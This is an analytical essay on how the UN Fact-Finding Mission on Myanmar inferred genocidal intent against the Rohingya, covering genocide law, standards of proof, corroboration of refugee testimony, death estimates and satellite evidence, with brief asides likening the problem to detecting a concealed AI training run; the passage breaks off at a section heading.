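# How the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar inferred genocidal intent, and whether its method could reveal concealed AI training

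## The mission, the 2017 attacks and the meaning of genocidal intent

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (the Mission) was a three-member body that the UN Human Rights Council set up in March 2017 to investigate human rights violations in Myanmar. In September 2018 it concluded that the circumstances of the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, warranted an inference of genocidal intent, meaning an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Myanmar never let the Mission's members into the country, and they could not question any serving official or soldier. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (the Court) ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time the Court had found a state responsible for the crime, as van den Berg and Deutsch (2026) reported in *World court finds Myanmar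 committed genocide against the Rohingya population*.

Anyone who suspects a company or government of hiding an AI training run has a similar problem. The people who know what happened have reasons not to tell, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

### The attacks and the flight to Bangladesh

Most Rohingya in Myanmar lived in Rakhine State, where they were a minority overall but the majority in the north. Myanmar's government recognises 135 "national races", which do not include the Rohingya. Officials generally call them "Bengali", which marks them as immigrants however long their families have lived in the country. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes how this exclusion left most Rohingya in effect stateless. They needed permission to travel between villages and to marry, and the authorities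 restricted how many children they could have. Two waves of violence in 2012 displaced more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya.

The Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) grew out of that violence. On 9 October 2016 it attacked three border police posts and killed nine officers. Myanmar's armed forces, the Tatmadaw, led what the authorities called "clearance operations" in response, and about 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Tatmadaw had long used such operations against ethnic armed groups elsewhere in the country, under a counterinsurgency policy from the 1960s that aimed to cut rebels off from food, money, intelligence and recruits.

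In the early hours of 25 August 2017, ARSA attacked again, hitting a military base and up to 30 security outposts and killing twelve security personnel. A few of its leaders had some arms and a little training, but many of the attackers were villagers with sticks and knives. The new clearance operations began within hours and spread to hundreds of villages in Maungdaw, Buthidaung and Rathedaung townships. Soldiers, often with other security forces and local Rakhine men, shot villagers, raped women and girls, and burned houses, sometimes with people inside. By mid-August 2018, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh.

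The exact number of dead is unknown. In its main report, the Mission called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. In the UN Human Rights Council's longer *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), it found that the operations directly caused more than 10,000 deaths. It also found that ARSA had committed serious abuses, including killing dozens of suspected informants. It confirmed that up to 100 Hindu villagers were killed but could not establish who was responsible.

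### The Mission and its exclusion from Myanmar

The Council created the Mission five months before the August 2017 attacks, which came to dominate its work. Its mandate was to establish the facts of alleged abuses by the security forces, above all in Rakhine State, so that those responsible would answer for them and the victims would get justice. Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia chaired it, with Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia as members. Their core staff of thirteen included five human rights officers, a legal adviser, a military adviser and a specialist in sexual violence, and they also had administrative support. The Mission read its mandate broadly enough to cover armed groups as well as the state, but limited its investigation to Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States from 2011 on.

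The Mission asked Myanmar for access in letters of 4 September 2017, 17 November 2017 and 29 January 2018, but received no official reply. On 27 March 2018 it sent a detailed list of questions, which also got no official reply. It asked to meet Myanmar's diplomats each time its members came to Geneva. There was some informal contact. Before publication, the Mission sent the government its draft findings for comment or correction and received no response.

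The Mission was convinced that entering Myanmar would not necessarily have given it more reliable information, because witnesses there risked reprisals for talking to the UN. This is a fair point about witnesses, but it is less persuasive about intent. The most useful evidence of intent would have been the Tatmadaw's own orders and planning documents and testimony from its officers, all of which a cooperative government could have supplied.

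### Genocide in law

Under Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention, which Myanmar ratified in 1956, genocide has two components. There must be at least one of five kinds of act against members of a protected group:

- killing them;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
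- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

Whoever commits the act must also intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. The Mission took the settled meaning of each of these terms from earlier judgments. "In part" means a substantial part, large enough for its loss to affect the group as a whole, and the people of one geographical area can qualify. "As such" means that the perpetrator chooses victims because they belong to the group. "Destroy" means physical or biological destruction, so forced assimilation or an attack on a group's culture does not count on its own.

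So the same acts can be genocide or some other crime, depending on what the perpetrator was trying to achieve. The Mission found that the same army had killed, raped and attacked civilians in Kachin and Shan States, and classed these acts as crimes against humanity and war crimes. It made its finding on genocidal intent only for the Rohingya.

Motive is separate from intent. A general might want to destroy a minority out of racial hatred or to free its land for settlers, and the intent would be the same either way. A prosecutor need not prove either motive, although evidence of hatred may well help to show what the general intended.

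Knowledge is also not enough for genocidal intent, at least on the usual reading of the Convention. A commander who orders his men to burn a string of villages may know that many of the inhabitants will die, but he has genocidal intent only if destroying the group is part of his purpose, and not just a consequence he foresees and accepts. (For crimes against humanity, the perpetrator must intend the particular crime and be aware of the wider attack on civilians, but need not aim to destroy a group.) The Mission's own reasoning sometimes starts from knowledge. It wrote, for instance, that commanders who ordered or condoned rape would have been aware that Rohingya survivors were less likely to marry and have children. Inferring a purpose from that knowledge takes more evidence.

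The hardest distinction to draw in this case is between destroying a group and driving it out. Expulsion, however brutal, is not destruction in law, and both sides accepted this in their oral pleadings before the Court, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026). A plan of expulsion would explain the flight of more than 700,000 people, and it could also explain killings, since an army may kill some villagers to frighten the rest into leaving. But the two aims can overlap. The Mission relied on a 2005 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in which the judges reasoned that a forced transfer could be expected to lead to a group's physical or biological destruction if it left the group unable to reconstitute itself. On that view, expulsion can be a means of destruction, but it must still be shown that someone was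 using it that way.

Direct evidence of this kind of purpose is rare. A signed order to destroy a people would be nearly conclusive, but officers with that aim have every reason not to sign one, and they control the archives. Courts therefore rely mostly on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which they can infer an unstated intent. They consider what the perpetrators did and said, whom they targeted and on what scale, and weigh this evidence together rather than act by act. The Mission did the same, using five sets of factors that ranged from official hate speech to the organisation of the attacks. Criminal trials add a safeguard, the only reasonable inference test, which lets judges infer intent from conduct only if no other reasonable inference explains that conduct.

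### Standards of proof

A standard of proof fixes how strong the evidence must be before an investigator or judge may treat something as established. From weakest to strongest, the ones that matter here are these:

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Let an ordinarily prudent person reasonably conclude that the thing happened | UN fact-finding bodies, including the Mission |
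| Balance of probabilities | Make it more likely than not | Most civil suits in common-law countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make it highly probable | Some civil cases with grave allegations, such as fraud |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions |

The Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. In practice, this standard is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes this standard and the only reasonable inference test as the two main hurdles for a state that alleges genocide.

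Only the balance of probabilities translates easily into a number (anything over 50 per cent). Reasonable grounds usually ranks below it, but the gap may be small. In paragraph 10 of the detailed findings, the Mission treated the standard as met when "a sufficient and reliable body of primary information, consistent with other information" would permit "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably conclude" that a case, incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. Concluding that something occurred goes further than suspecting it. The Mission added that its standard was lower than the one for criminal proceedings.

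The Mission's definition of "reasonable grounds" covers cases, incidents and patterns of conduct, which an eyewitness or a camera can at least partly record. The definition does not mention intent, but the Mission also applied the phrase to its conclusion about intent. Later in the UN Human Rights Council's detailed findings, the Mission explained that there were reasonable grounds for alleging a crime if a competent prosecutor would have enough to proceed with an investigation and prepare a case. This threshold for opening a case is much lower than the one for predicting that the case would succeed.

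### What the Mission concluded in 2018

The Mission found that the security forces' treatment of the Rohingya included four of the five kinds of act: killing, serious bodily and mental harm, destructive living conditions, and measures to prevent births. It did not find the fifth, the forcible transfer of children. The evidence was more direct for some acts than for others. For killing, the Mission cited large massacres in five locations. For living conditions, it combined years of restrictions on food, movement and health care with the mass expulsions and the erasure of villages. It was most tentative about births, where it relied on local orders that restricted marriage and childbearing, and on sexual violence that, in its words, "may have been aimed at affecting their reproductive capacity".

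In paragraph 1441 of its detailed findings, the Mission concluded "on reasonable grounds, that the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present". The better-known wording comes from Darusman's presentation to the Human Rights Council that September. He told the Council that all the circumstances "were such as to warrant an inference of genocidal intent", according to UN Geneva's summary of the session, *Human Rights Council holds interactive dialogue with the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission*. This wording is slightly stronger, since factors can allow an inference without calling for it. Myanmar's delegation replied that its government could accept neither the Mission's mandate nor its findings, and pointed to the government's own commission of enquiry.

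The UN Human Rights Council's main report therefore called for senior officers to be investigated and prosecuted, so that a competent court could determine their liability for genocide. The Mission published six names: Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief; Soe Win, his deputy; Aung Kyaw Zaw, who headed a bureau of special operations; Maung Maung Soe of the Western Command; and Aung Aung and Than Oo, the commanders of the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions. It kept a longer list in its archives for any credible body pursuing accountability.

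The Mission compared the evidence with the factors from which international tribunals had inferred genocidal intent in earlier cases, and found those factors present. It said that it was neither a court nor a prosecutor, and it did not conclude that any particular person had genocidal intent. It also held that nobody can find genocide "in the abstract", because intent belongs to particular people at a particular moment. A criminal court would also have to hear a defence, which the Mission never received, test the evidence against each accused separately, and acquit if a reasonable doubt remained.

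The Court decides whether a state has broken its obligations under the Convention. It cannot prosecute individuals, as explained on the *ICJ* page of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a later UN body that collects evidence fit for criminal trials. Even a judgment against Myanmar would therefore leave the guilt of the six officers undecided.

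## How interviews with refugees became findings of fact

Most of what the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar established about the soldiers' conduct in Rohingya villages came from people who had fled. For its *Report of the detailed findings* (2018), the Mission held 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, more than 600 of them about the 2017 operations. The reliability of those findings depends on who these people were, how the Mission checked their accounts, and whom it could not interview.

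### Choosing and questioning witnesses

The Mission sent a team to interview refugees as soon as the exodus began, and its staff returned repeatedly until July 2018, for several weeks at a time. Members travelled to Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom. China and India did not answer requests to visit. Nearly 40 per cent of the interviewees were women. Besides Rohingya, the Mission interviewed ethnic Rakhine, Bamar (the country's majority group), Hindus, members of armed groups and some former officials.

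Staff picked some interviewees loosely at random, by walking into different parts of a camp without prior arrangement. On each trip to Bangladesh they also looked for the newest arrivals, and when investigating a particular village they sought out people who could corroborate what others had told them. They did not draw names from a list, so the share of interviewees who saw a killing cannot be used to estimate the share of all Rohingya who did.

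The Mission held most interviews face to face and in private, with a professional interpreter where necessary, and a few remotely over secure channels. It kept a summary of each interview in a confidential database, along with any conditions the witness had set on its use. Where staff worked through an interpreter, the quotations in the detailed findings are the interpreter's English. This matters little for establishing whether a village burned, but more for establishing technical details or a soldier's exact words. For example, many witnesses described "launchers" that made a loud explosion and set whole buildings alight. The Mission thought the word probably meant a weapon firing munitions that explode on impact.

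To judge a witness's credibility, interviewers considered possible biases and political interests, the person's age and trauma, how long ago the events were, how the person knew about them, and why they were talking. Interviewers separately assessed whether the information was right by checking whether it was consistent with itself and with other evidence. This separation is sensible because an honest witness can be wrong, as when someone watching from a hillside may misjudge who fired.

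### The corroboration rules

The Mission's "first-hand" category included eyewitness testimony, satellite images, authenticated photographs and videos, public admissions by officials, laws and internal documents, and statistics based on a sound method.

Under paragraph 11 of the detailed findings, the Mission required at least one credible first-hand source for an individual incident, and independent support from at least one other credible source. For major incidents, it gathered multiple accounts from victims and eyewitnesses. For a pattern of conduct, it required multiple credible first-hand sources that agreed with the rest of the evidence. It undertook to say when it used information that did not meet these rules.

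The second source for an incident could be second-hand. Paragraph 14 allowed the Mission to use a witness who had heard of the event from someone they knew, or a summary of testimony in a human rights group's publication. The rule was therefore weaker than a requirement for two eyewitnesses. It also depended heavily on the sources being independent, but these paragraphs set no test for independence. For example, two neighbours who discussed an attack while travelling to Bangladesh might not be independent sources.

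Paragraph 12 relaxed the rule for torture and sexual violence, where a second source was often missing. One credible first-hand account was enough if it was consistent with what the Mission knew of the incident, or with the established pattern of similar incidents in the area. The account also had to match what the interviewer could see, such as scars or signs of trauma. Soldiers often raped women inside houses or military compounds and killed others who were there, so a strict two-source rule would have excluded many of the worst cases.

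But the exception can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose the Mission has decided that soldiers commonly gang-raped women during the operations, and a woman then describes a gang rape by soldiers. The Mission accepts her account because it fits the pattern, then counts it as further evidence of the pattern. If the Mission accepted every account this way, it would have no independent evidence of the pattern.

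A known pattern can properly make a single account more believable, but it should not be counted twice. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman is four times as likely to give a certain account if the rape happened as if it did not. From even odds, her account brings the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the pattern had already put the odds at 5 to 1, the same account brings them to 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. An investigator can then be 95 per cent confident that this rape happened. But when he uses the case as evidence for the pattern, he can count only what her account contributed, because the rest of his confidence came from the pattern.

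So the pattern needs support from outside the rule, and there was a good deal of it. Relatives and neighbours described soldiers taking women and girls away. Some survivors had injuries that matched their accounts. Clinics in Bangladesh reported more requests for late abortions in March and April 2018, and aid organisations saw more pregnant women and girls that May and June, about nine months after the attacks. These medical reports are good evidence of widespread rape but weaker evidence of who committed it, since clinic staff learned that from the patients. The Mission also cited a clause in Myanmar's repatriation agreement with Bangladesh on children born of "unwarranted incidents", and read it as an implicit admission that many rapes had occurred. This seems a stretch, because the clause does not give the number of such children or identify their fathers.

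The central finding, that soldiers raped many Rohingya women, is therefore not circular. The more detailed statistics are more vulnerable to circularity. The Mission reported that 80 per cent of the rapes it corroborated were gang rapes, and that the Tatmadaw committed 82 per cent of those. The Mission could accept a single account of gang rape by soldiers because it fitted the pattern, but a single account of rape by one civilian would have fitted less well, so the rule may have raised both percentages.

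The same problem extends beyond sexual violence. Paragraph 14 allowed any first-hand account to be corroborated by, among other material, general descriptions of patterns of conduct from experts and published reports. In principle, one witness to a shooting plus a human rights group's description of similar shootings could have met the ordinary rule. The largest incidents had so many witnesses that they did not depend on this kind of corroboration.

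### The massacre at Min Gyi

Min Gyi, which the Rohingya call Tula Toli, is a group of hamlets in Maungdaw township with a river on three sides. About 4,300 Rohingya and 400 ethnic Rakhine lived there. According to the government, ARSA attacked police checkpoints nearby on 25 and 26 August 2017, and villagers told the Mission they heard gunfire on those days. Between 26 and 29 August, soldiers attacked and burned Rohingya villages across the river, and some inhabitants fled to Min Gyi. Min Gyi's Rakhine chairman told people soldiers would come but would not harm them.

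Soldiers entered from the north between eight and nine in the morning on 30 August, with police and armed local men. They opened fire and began burning houses. Some villagers reached the hills, while others ran to a large sandbank between the river and the soldiers. Some swam across. Others drowned, many of them children or elderly people, and soldiers shot others in the water.

Hundreds of people remained on the sandbank. The soldiers separated the men from the women and children and shot the men, then killed wounded survivors with knives. With the help of local Rakhine, they threw the bodies into pits and burned them. They also killed children. They took women and girls in groups of five to seven to houses in the village, where they beat, raped and often stabbed them. They then locked the doors and set fire to the houses, from which a few women escaped.

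The witnesses agreed closely on this sequence. The Mission cited 13 interviews for the killing of the men, 20 for the burning of the bodies and 17 for the locked and burning houses. Everyone it interviewed about the massacre identified Tatmadaw soldiers as the main attackers. Women who had escaped from the houses had serious burns and stab wounds consistent with their accounts. Satellite images showed about 440 burned structures and an intact Rakhine village nearby.

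Fewer interviews supported other details. The Mission cited five interviews for soldiers throwing children into the river, two for throwing children onto a fire and only one for shooting children at this stage. Thirteen interviewees mentioned a helicopter overhead. The Mission wrote that some saw it land in the Rakhine village and unload petrol, but it cited five interviews for the landing and four different ones for the petrol. This is unsurprising, since people were running in different directions and saw different parts of the attack, but it means the massacre as a whole is much better established than some of its details.

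The Mission reported no outright contradictions among these witnesses, but outsiders cannot check for any because the interview records are confidential. One paragraph of the report cites a rape survivor who lost a 28-day-old baby. Three paragraphs later, the report cites a rape survivor who also lost a 28-day-old baby, under the next interview code. Outsiders cannot tell whether these are two women or one woman whose code was mistyped.

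The Mission was also less certain which soldiers were there. Two interviewees recognised the shoulder patch of the Western Command. Others described helmeted soldiers in camouflage, whom the Mission believed to be from the 99th Light Infantry Division. Other sources that the Mission considered credible placed the division in Min Gyi during the attack. The identification matters because the Mission named the division's commander for investigation.

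Rohingya volunteers in the camps counted at least 750 dead, including at least 400 residents of Min Gyi. The Mission could not verify the full list, though it interviewed dozens of people who had lost many relatives there. It also could not verify the government's allegation that ARSA had burned the homes of another minority, the Mro, in a nearby village. Satellite images confirmed the burning but did not show who was responsible. Min Gyi was later one of the three places that judges at the International Court of Justice examined at greatest length in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026).

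### The estimate of 10,000 deaths

Nobody could count the dead directly. Soldiers had burned or buried many of the bodies, and bulldozers later cleared large areas. The 2014 census had left out the Rohingya, and the Mission could not get the authorities' household lists. In November 2017 the Tatmadaw's own investigators announced 520 deaths: 376 people they called ARSA terrorists, 131 people from several communities and 13 members of the security forces.

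The most informative evidence came from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, which surveyed refugee settlements in Bangladesh that same month. As MSF's *Rohingya crisis* explains, its teams sampled 2,434 households with 11,426 members across six surveys. They asked the head of each household who had died since late May, when, where and how. From the answers, MSF calculated that 2.26 per cent of the population had died between 25 August and 24 September. It applied this rate to the roughly 504,000 new arrivals in the settlements it had surveyed:

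0.0226 × 504,000 ≈ 11,400 deaths

The estimate was 11,393 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9,425 to 13,759. Violence, mostly shooting, caused 71.7 per cent of these deaths. The daily death rate was 13.3 times the rate for the same population over the preceding three months, so ordinary mortality explains very little of the total.

The Mission compared these results with lists of names that Rohingya volunteers had compiled from victims' families. It also noted a much higher estimate by the International State Crime Initiative, a research centre at Queen Mary University of London.

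| Source | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tatmadaw investigators | Deaths they acknowledged, all sides | 520 |
| Rohingya volunteers | People on a list of those killed, still incomplete | 9,208, plus 1,358 missing |
| MSF, violent deaths | First month, settlements surveyed | 6,759–9,867 |
| MSF, all deaths | First month, settlements surveyed | 9,425–13,759 |
| International State Crime Initiative | Estimated final toll | 22,000–25,000 |

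The Mission called its estimate of "up to 10,000" deaths conservative because it judged that its own information broadly agreed with the volunteers' lists and the surveys. It did not use a formula to calculate the figure from their numbers. By September 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, was speaking of at least 10,000 deaths, according to UN Geneva, which makes 10,000 the minimum rather than the top of a cautious estimate.

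MSF's surveys support "at least 10,000 died as a result" well, but 10,000 killed by violence is closer to a middle estimate than a minimum. The surveys covered about 80 per cent of the new arrivals. If the other 20 per cent had lost relatives at the same rate, the total for all causes would be at least 11,700, using the low end of the interval. Subtracting the roughly 1,000 deaths that would have happened anyway leaves more than 10,000. The same scaling gives about 10,150 violent deaths, with a range from 8,400 to 12,300.

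MSF thought its figures were probably too low, and there are good reasons to agree. Its method missed families in which everyone had died and people who had not yet escaped from Myanmar. The estimate also stops after a month, although the operations continued. Some deaths may have been counted twice, however, because two related households could both report the same dead relative. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court later found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 people killed.

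The volunteers and MSF used very different methods, so their rough agreement is reassuring. But both relied on surviving relatives in the same camps, so both could have missed the same deaths. MSF also did not ask who had killed each person or whether the victim was fighting. The estimate shows the scale of the killing, but evidence about who the killers and victims were has to come from other sources.

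### Weaknesses of the interview evidence

The Mission mostly heard from people who had escaped. The people who saw the most at Min Gyi often died there, which would lead interviewers to miss killings. But interviews in the camps could also overstate how uniform the attacks were, because people from villages that soldiers left alone had less reason to flee. The size of the exodus limits this second problem, as do satellite images, which also cover villages whose inhabitants stayed.

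Fear also limited the evidence the Mission could collect. Many potential witnesses were afraid of reprisals against themselves or their families, and aid workers and diplomats feared losing their access to Myanmar. The Mission dropped several leads because it could not protect the people involved.

The gap is more serious for ARSA's conduct. Most of ARSA's alleged victims stayed in Rakhine State, and the Mission did not try to contact them because doing so could endanger them. Even in Bangladesh, many Rohingya were reluctant to discuss the group because they feared it or did not want to distract from what the army had done. The Mission did interview some ARSA participants, and it corroborated 17 of the group's attacks on 25 August. But its witnesses were least forthcoming about the insurgency, and Myanmar's defence was that it had been fighting one.

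Refugees living close together will also talk about what happened to them, and details from one person's story can pass into another's memory. The Mission's best protection against this was to interview people who had just crossed the border, and it favoured new arrivals on later trips. Its interviewers also asked witnesses how they knew what they described. Rumour cannot explain matching wounds, and it is a poor explanation for consistent accounts from people who fled different villages by different routes. It could more easily explain a striking detail that only a few witnesses reported, such as the petrol from the helicopter.

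Journalists and human rights groups had already interviewed many refugees, and a witness who has told a story several times may have settled into a fixed version. As far as possible, the Mission chose people who had not spoken to any other organisation or media outlet, and confirmed this before the interview. Yet it also accepted other organisations' summaries as corroboration, and these could rest on the same repeated accounts. It tried to interview the people who wrote them about their methods, and it did not accept an outside report as proof of an incident without a first-hand source. Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team before the Court, argued that such reports needed careful scrutiny. Courthouse News reported him as saying that judges could not simply assume a report proved the fact for which a party cited it.

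Nobody cross-examined the Mission's witnesses, either. Ko Ko Hlaing, who appeared for Myanmar, called the Mission's findings a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*. The Court heard three eyewitnesses from attacked villages in closed session, but it had to decide separately how much weight to give the many written witness statements. The Mission had never claimed to meet a criminal standard.

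Few of the witnesses were perpetrators, and this is the hardest gap to fill. The Mission accepted perpetrators as first-hand sources, but it could not reach serving soldiers, so it studied officials' public statements instead. Victims also reported some of what soldiers had said. One woman recalled a soldier saying, while he and others raped her and her sister, that they were going to kill Rohingya. Few women could give such evidence, because most Rohingya women and girls do not understand Burmese. The interviews are therefore much stronger evidence of what soldiers did than of what their commanders had told them to do.

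## What satellite images and other remote evidence added

Satellite images let the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar check refugees' accounts against a record that neither the refugees nor the Tatmadaw had made. They also covered far more places than the interviews did. The Mission verified clearance operations in 54 locations and had first-hand accounts of operations in another 22, while satellite analysts found damage in 392 settlements. But the images showed only what had happened to buildings and land, so the Mission needed other evidence to establish who had burned the villages and why.

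### How analysts read the images

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis programme, analysed satellite images for the Mission. Its map *Destroyed areas in Buthidaung, Maungdaw, and Rathedaung Townships of Rakhine State* (2018), prepared at the Mission's request, lists images from four commercial satellites, dated from 31 August 2017 to March 2018. The American company DigitalGlobe owned the images, and UNOSAT obtained them through the US State Department.

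Each pixel in the satellite images covered a square of ground 31 to 50 centimetres wide. Even at 50 centimetres, a six-by-eight-metre house fills nearly 200 pixels, so an analyst can tell whether it still has a roof. A person standing beside it fills about one pixel. Analysts could therefore count burned houses but could not tell a soldier from a villager, much as a picture of a data centre shows the building but not what its computers are doing.

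The basic method was to compare images from before and after. A burned house leaves ash and blackened ground, while a bulldozer leaves bare soil. The destruction must have happened between the last image that shows a village intact and the first that shows it in ruins. For Min Gyi, where witnesses described a massacre on 30 August 2017, the Mission published images from 25 May and 16 September. The images show that the Rohingya hamlets burned at some point in those 16 weeks, but the exact date comes only from the witnesses.

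The gaps were wide partly because the attacks came during the monsoon, when cloud often hides the ground. The Daily Star's *Rohingya crisis* explains that the Mission's published maps gave date ranges because of cloud cover and the timing of satellite passes. The Mission used the same date, 16 September, for the destruction it saw at Min Gyi, Inn Din and five other places where witnesses described attacks. This was probably the first clear view of many villages, which may have burned earlier.

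For the earlier clearance operations, Human Rights Watch's *Burma* (2016) gave some much tighter date ranges. Several covered a single day, including 9–10 October 2016, immediately after ARSA's first attacks, while another ran from 22 October to 3 November. The organisation counted at least 1,500 destroyed buildings and concluded from the images and refugee interviews that the military was responsible.

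Heat detection can narrow the date of a fire further, to within hours. MODIS and VIIRS, two types of instrument on US satellites that pass over most of the Earth every day, detect infrared radiation from active fires. Their pixels are hundreds of metres across, too coarse to show which houses are burning. They can also miss fires that are hidden by thick cloud or that start and die out between passes.

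Human Rights Watch's *Satellite-Based Damage Assessment of Villages in Rakhine State, Burma* (2017) used both high-resolution images and heat detections. By 14 September 2017, the organisation had used the images to identify 35 villages with extensive destruction and heat detections to identify another 26. It gave the total as 62, although these figures add up to 61. Its analysts counted individual buildings in six of the 35 villages and found 948 destroyed. A heat detection was certain evidence of a fire in or near a village, but analysts needed a clear image to measure the damage.

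### How much burned

UNOSAT (2018) made the fullest count by comparing the images with a list of all 993 known towns and villages in the three townships of northern Rakhine State.

| Township | Settlements | Damaged or destroyed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maungdaw | 399 | 277 | 69% |
| Buthidaung | 371 | 96 | 26% |
| Rathedaung | 223 | 19 | 9% |
| Total | 993 | 392 | 39% |

Of the 392 settlements, 178 had lost more than 90 per cent of their buildings and the other 214 had lost some. The Mission's main report put the number of destroyed structures at 37,700 or more. UNOSAT estimated the number of structures and did not inspect any of them on the ground.

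The Mission's detailed findings put the share of villages hit at "more than 40 per cent", slightly above what UNOSAT's numbers support. More importantly, the 993 settlements include Rakhine and other non-Rohingya villages, few of which burned. The share of Rohingya settlements hit must therefore have been higher, but UNOSAT's count does not separate them.

According to the Mission, more than 80 per cent of the destruction happened in the first three weeks. The Mission may have chosen that period because it ends almost exactly when the 16 September images were taken. The burning then slowed. By 25 September analysts had identified about 2,300 hectares of destroyed structures, and UNOSAT (2017) found only another 20 hectares by 1 October, along with six new fires.

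The published count of burned villages rose from 62 in mid-September to 288 in October and 392 the following March. If most of the destruction happened in the first three weeks, the count of 62 missed most of the villages that had already burned, and later images filled in the gaps. The rising counts should not be read as a steady spread of arson.

Even so, Human Rights Watch found that some of the burning came after 5 September, the date Myanmar's government gave for the end of the operations, according to The Financial Express' *288 villages, tens of thousands of structures torched*.

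Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, said on 19 September that more than half of the Muslim villages in Rakhine State were intact. This may have been true of the state as a whole, but it was almost certainly false for Maungdaw township, where about seven in ten settlements of all kinds were damaged. It was also a weak defence, because an army can leave most of a region's villages intact and still burn 40 per cent of them, which in this case meant nearly 400.

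### Why selective burning mattered

Min Gyi's Rakhine village survived beside burned Rohingya hamlets. At Chut Pyin in Rathedaung, where the Mission's witnesses described another massacre, the Rakhine hamlet also survived, while the whole Rohingya village a short distance away burned.

Koe Tan Kauk, on the coast, had two Rohingya villages, two Rakhine villages and two camps for Rohingya displaced by the violence of 2012. All four Rohingya settlements burned and both Rakhine villages survived. If fire had struck four of the six places at random, the chance of hitting exactly the Rohingya ones would have been 1 in 15, because there are 15 ways to choose four places from six. Luck could explain one such result, but not the same result in village after village. The calculation is only a rough guide because neighbouring settlements do not burn independently.

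Selective burning therefore rules out accident, and makes stray fire from a battle a poor explanation. It suggests that whoever lit the fires distinguished between Rohingya homes and others. The few exceptions included homes of the Mro minority that burned near Min Gyi.

The satellite images do not show why the army singled out Rohingya villages. ARSA recruited among the Rohingya, so the burning is consistent with an attempt to deprive ARSA of shelter. It is also consistent with an attempt to punish the Rohingya collectively, drive them out or destroy them as a group.

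### Inn Din

Inn Din is a group of settlements on the coast of Maungdaw township. About 7,000 people lived there, 90 per cent of them Rohingya. Most of the others lived in two small Rakhine hamlets. ARSA did not attack Inn Din on 25 August, though it attacked police posts to the north and south. Witnesses told the Mission that soldiers and Rakhine men then moved through the Rohingya settlements for up to a week, shooting and stabbing people and burning houses. In one hamlet, a large group of Rohingya men tried to keep the attackers out, and soldiers opened fire on them.

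According to UNOSAT's analysis, fire had destroyed most and possibly all of the Rohingya buildings by 16 September. The neighbouring village of Pae Youne was unharmed. It was a "model village", a type that the government built largely to settle Rakhine people in the area.

Reuters journalists, two of them Burmese citizens working inside the country, found evidence that satellites could not supply. Buddhist villagers told them that the military and paramilitary police had organised residents of Inn Din and at least two other villages to torch Rohingya homes, according to the version of the investigation in bdnews24's *Rohingya crisis*. Three paramilitary police officers and a fourth officer in an intelligence unit said that an order to "clear" the Rohingya hamlets had come down the chain of command from the military.

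These sources are especially persuasive because they were implicating their own side. They also identify who lit the fires and on whose orders, which the images don't show. But officers could have understood "clear" as an order to drive people out or to kill them.

The journalists also investigated the killing of ten Rohingya men. Soldiers picked the men out of several hundred people on the beach on 1 September, and the ten died the next morning. InterAksyon's *Massacre* (2018), another version of the Reuters report, quotes a retired soldier who helped dig the grave. Two gravediggers said that Buddhist villagers had hacked at least two of the men to death and that troops had shot the rest.

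Reuters also had photographs, including two from successive days that show the ten captives kneeling in a row and a third that shows their bodies in a shallow grave, according to Firstpost's *Massacre in Myanmar*. A Buddhist village elder supplied a picture of the captives, and witnesses confirmed it was genuine. In December 2017 the police arrested the two Burmese reporters, Wa Lone and Kyaw Soe Oo, for allegedly obtaining confidential documents. On 10 January 2018 the military acknowledged that the ten men had died in a massacre and that Buddhist villagers had attacked some of them. The reporters still spent 511 days in detention, even though, according to Reuters, a police officer named Moe Yan Naing had testified that the authorities set them up.

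Images from the following months show that bulldozers had cleared most of the burned Rohingya properties at Inn Din by 16 February 2018, along with trees and other vegetation. At Myin Hlut, further up the coast, they had removed every building by 13 February.

Clearing a burned village with heavy machinery five months later takes planning and official permission, whereas a mob or an undisciplined unit might burn one without either. The clearance also destroyed physical evidence, such as graves and spent cartridges, though the images cannot show whether this was deliberate. The images did preserve a record of the village as it had been.

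The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar later found that the authorities had razed Rohingya villages and then built security outposts on some of the cleared land, according to The Star's *Myanmar army razed Rohingya villages to build security outposts, UN-backed report says* (2025). Its investigators used official records, witnesses and satellite images, and concluded that the authorities had known from the records who held the land. They also found systematic destruction of mosques, cemeteries and farmland.

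In its 2026 judgment, the International Court of Justice treated the burning and razing, together with the organised resettlement of other communities in formerly Rohingya areas, as a sign that Myanmar had selectively targeted the Rohingya. This seems right, but rebuilding is better evidence of a plan to keep the Rohingya from returning than of a plan to kill them, and an outpost on the site of a village would serve either purpose.

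### The claim that the Rohingya burned their own homes

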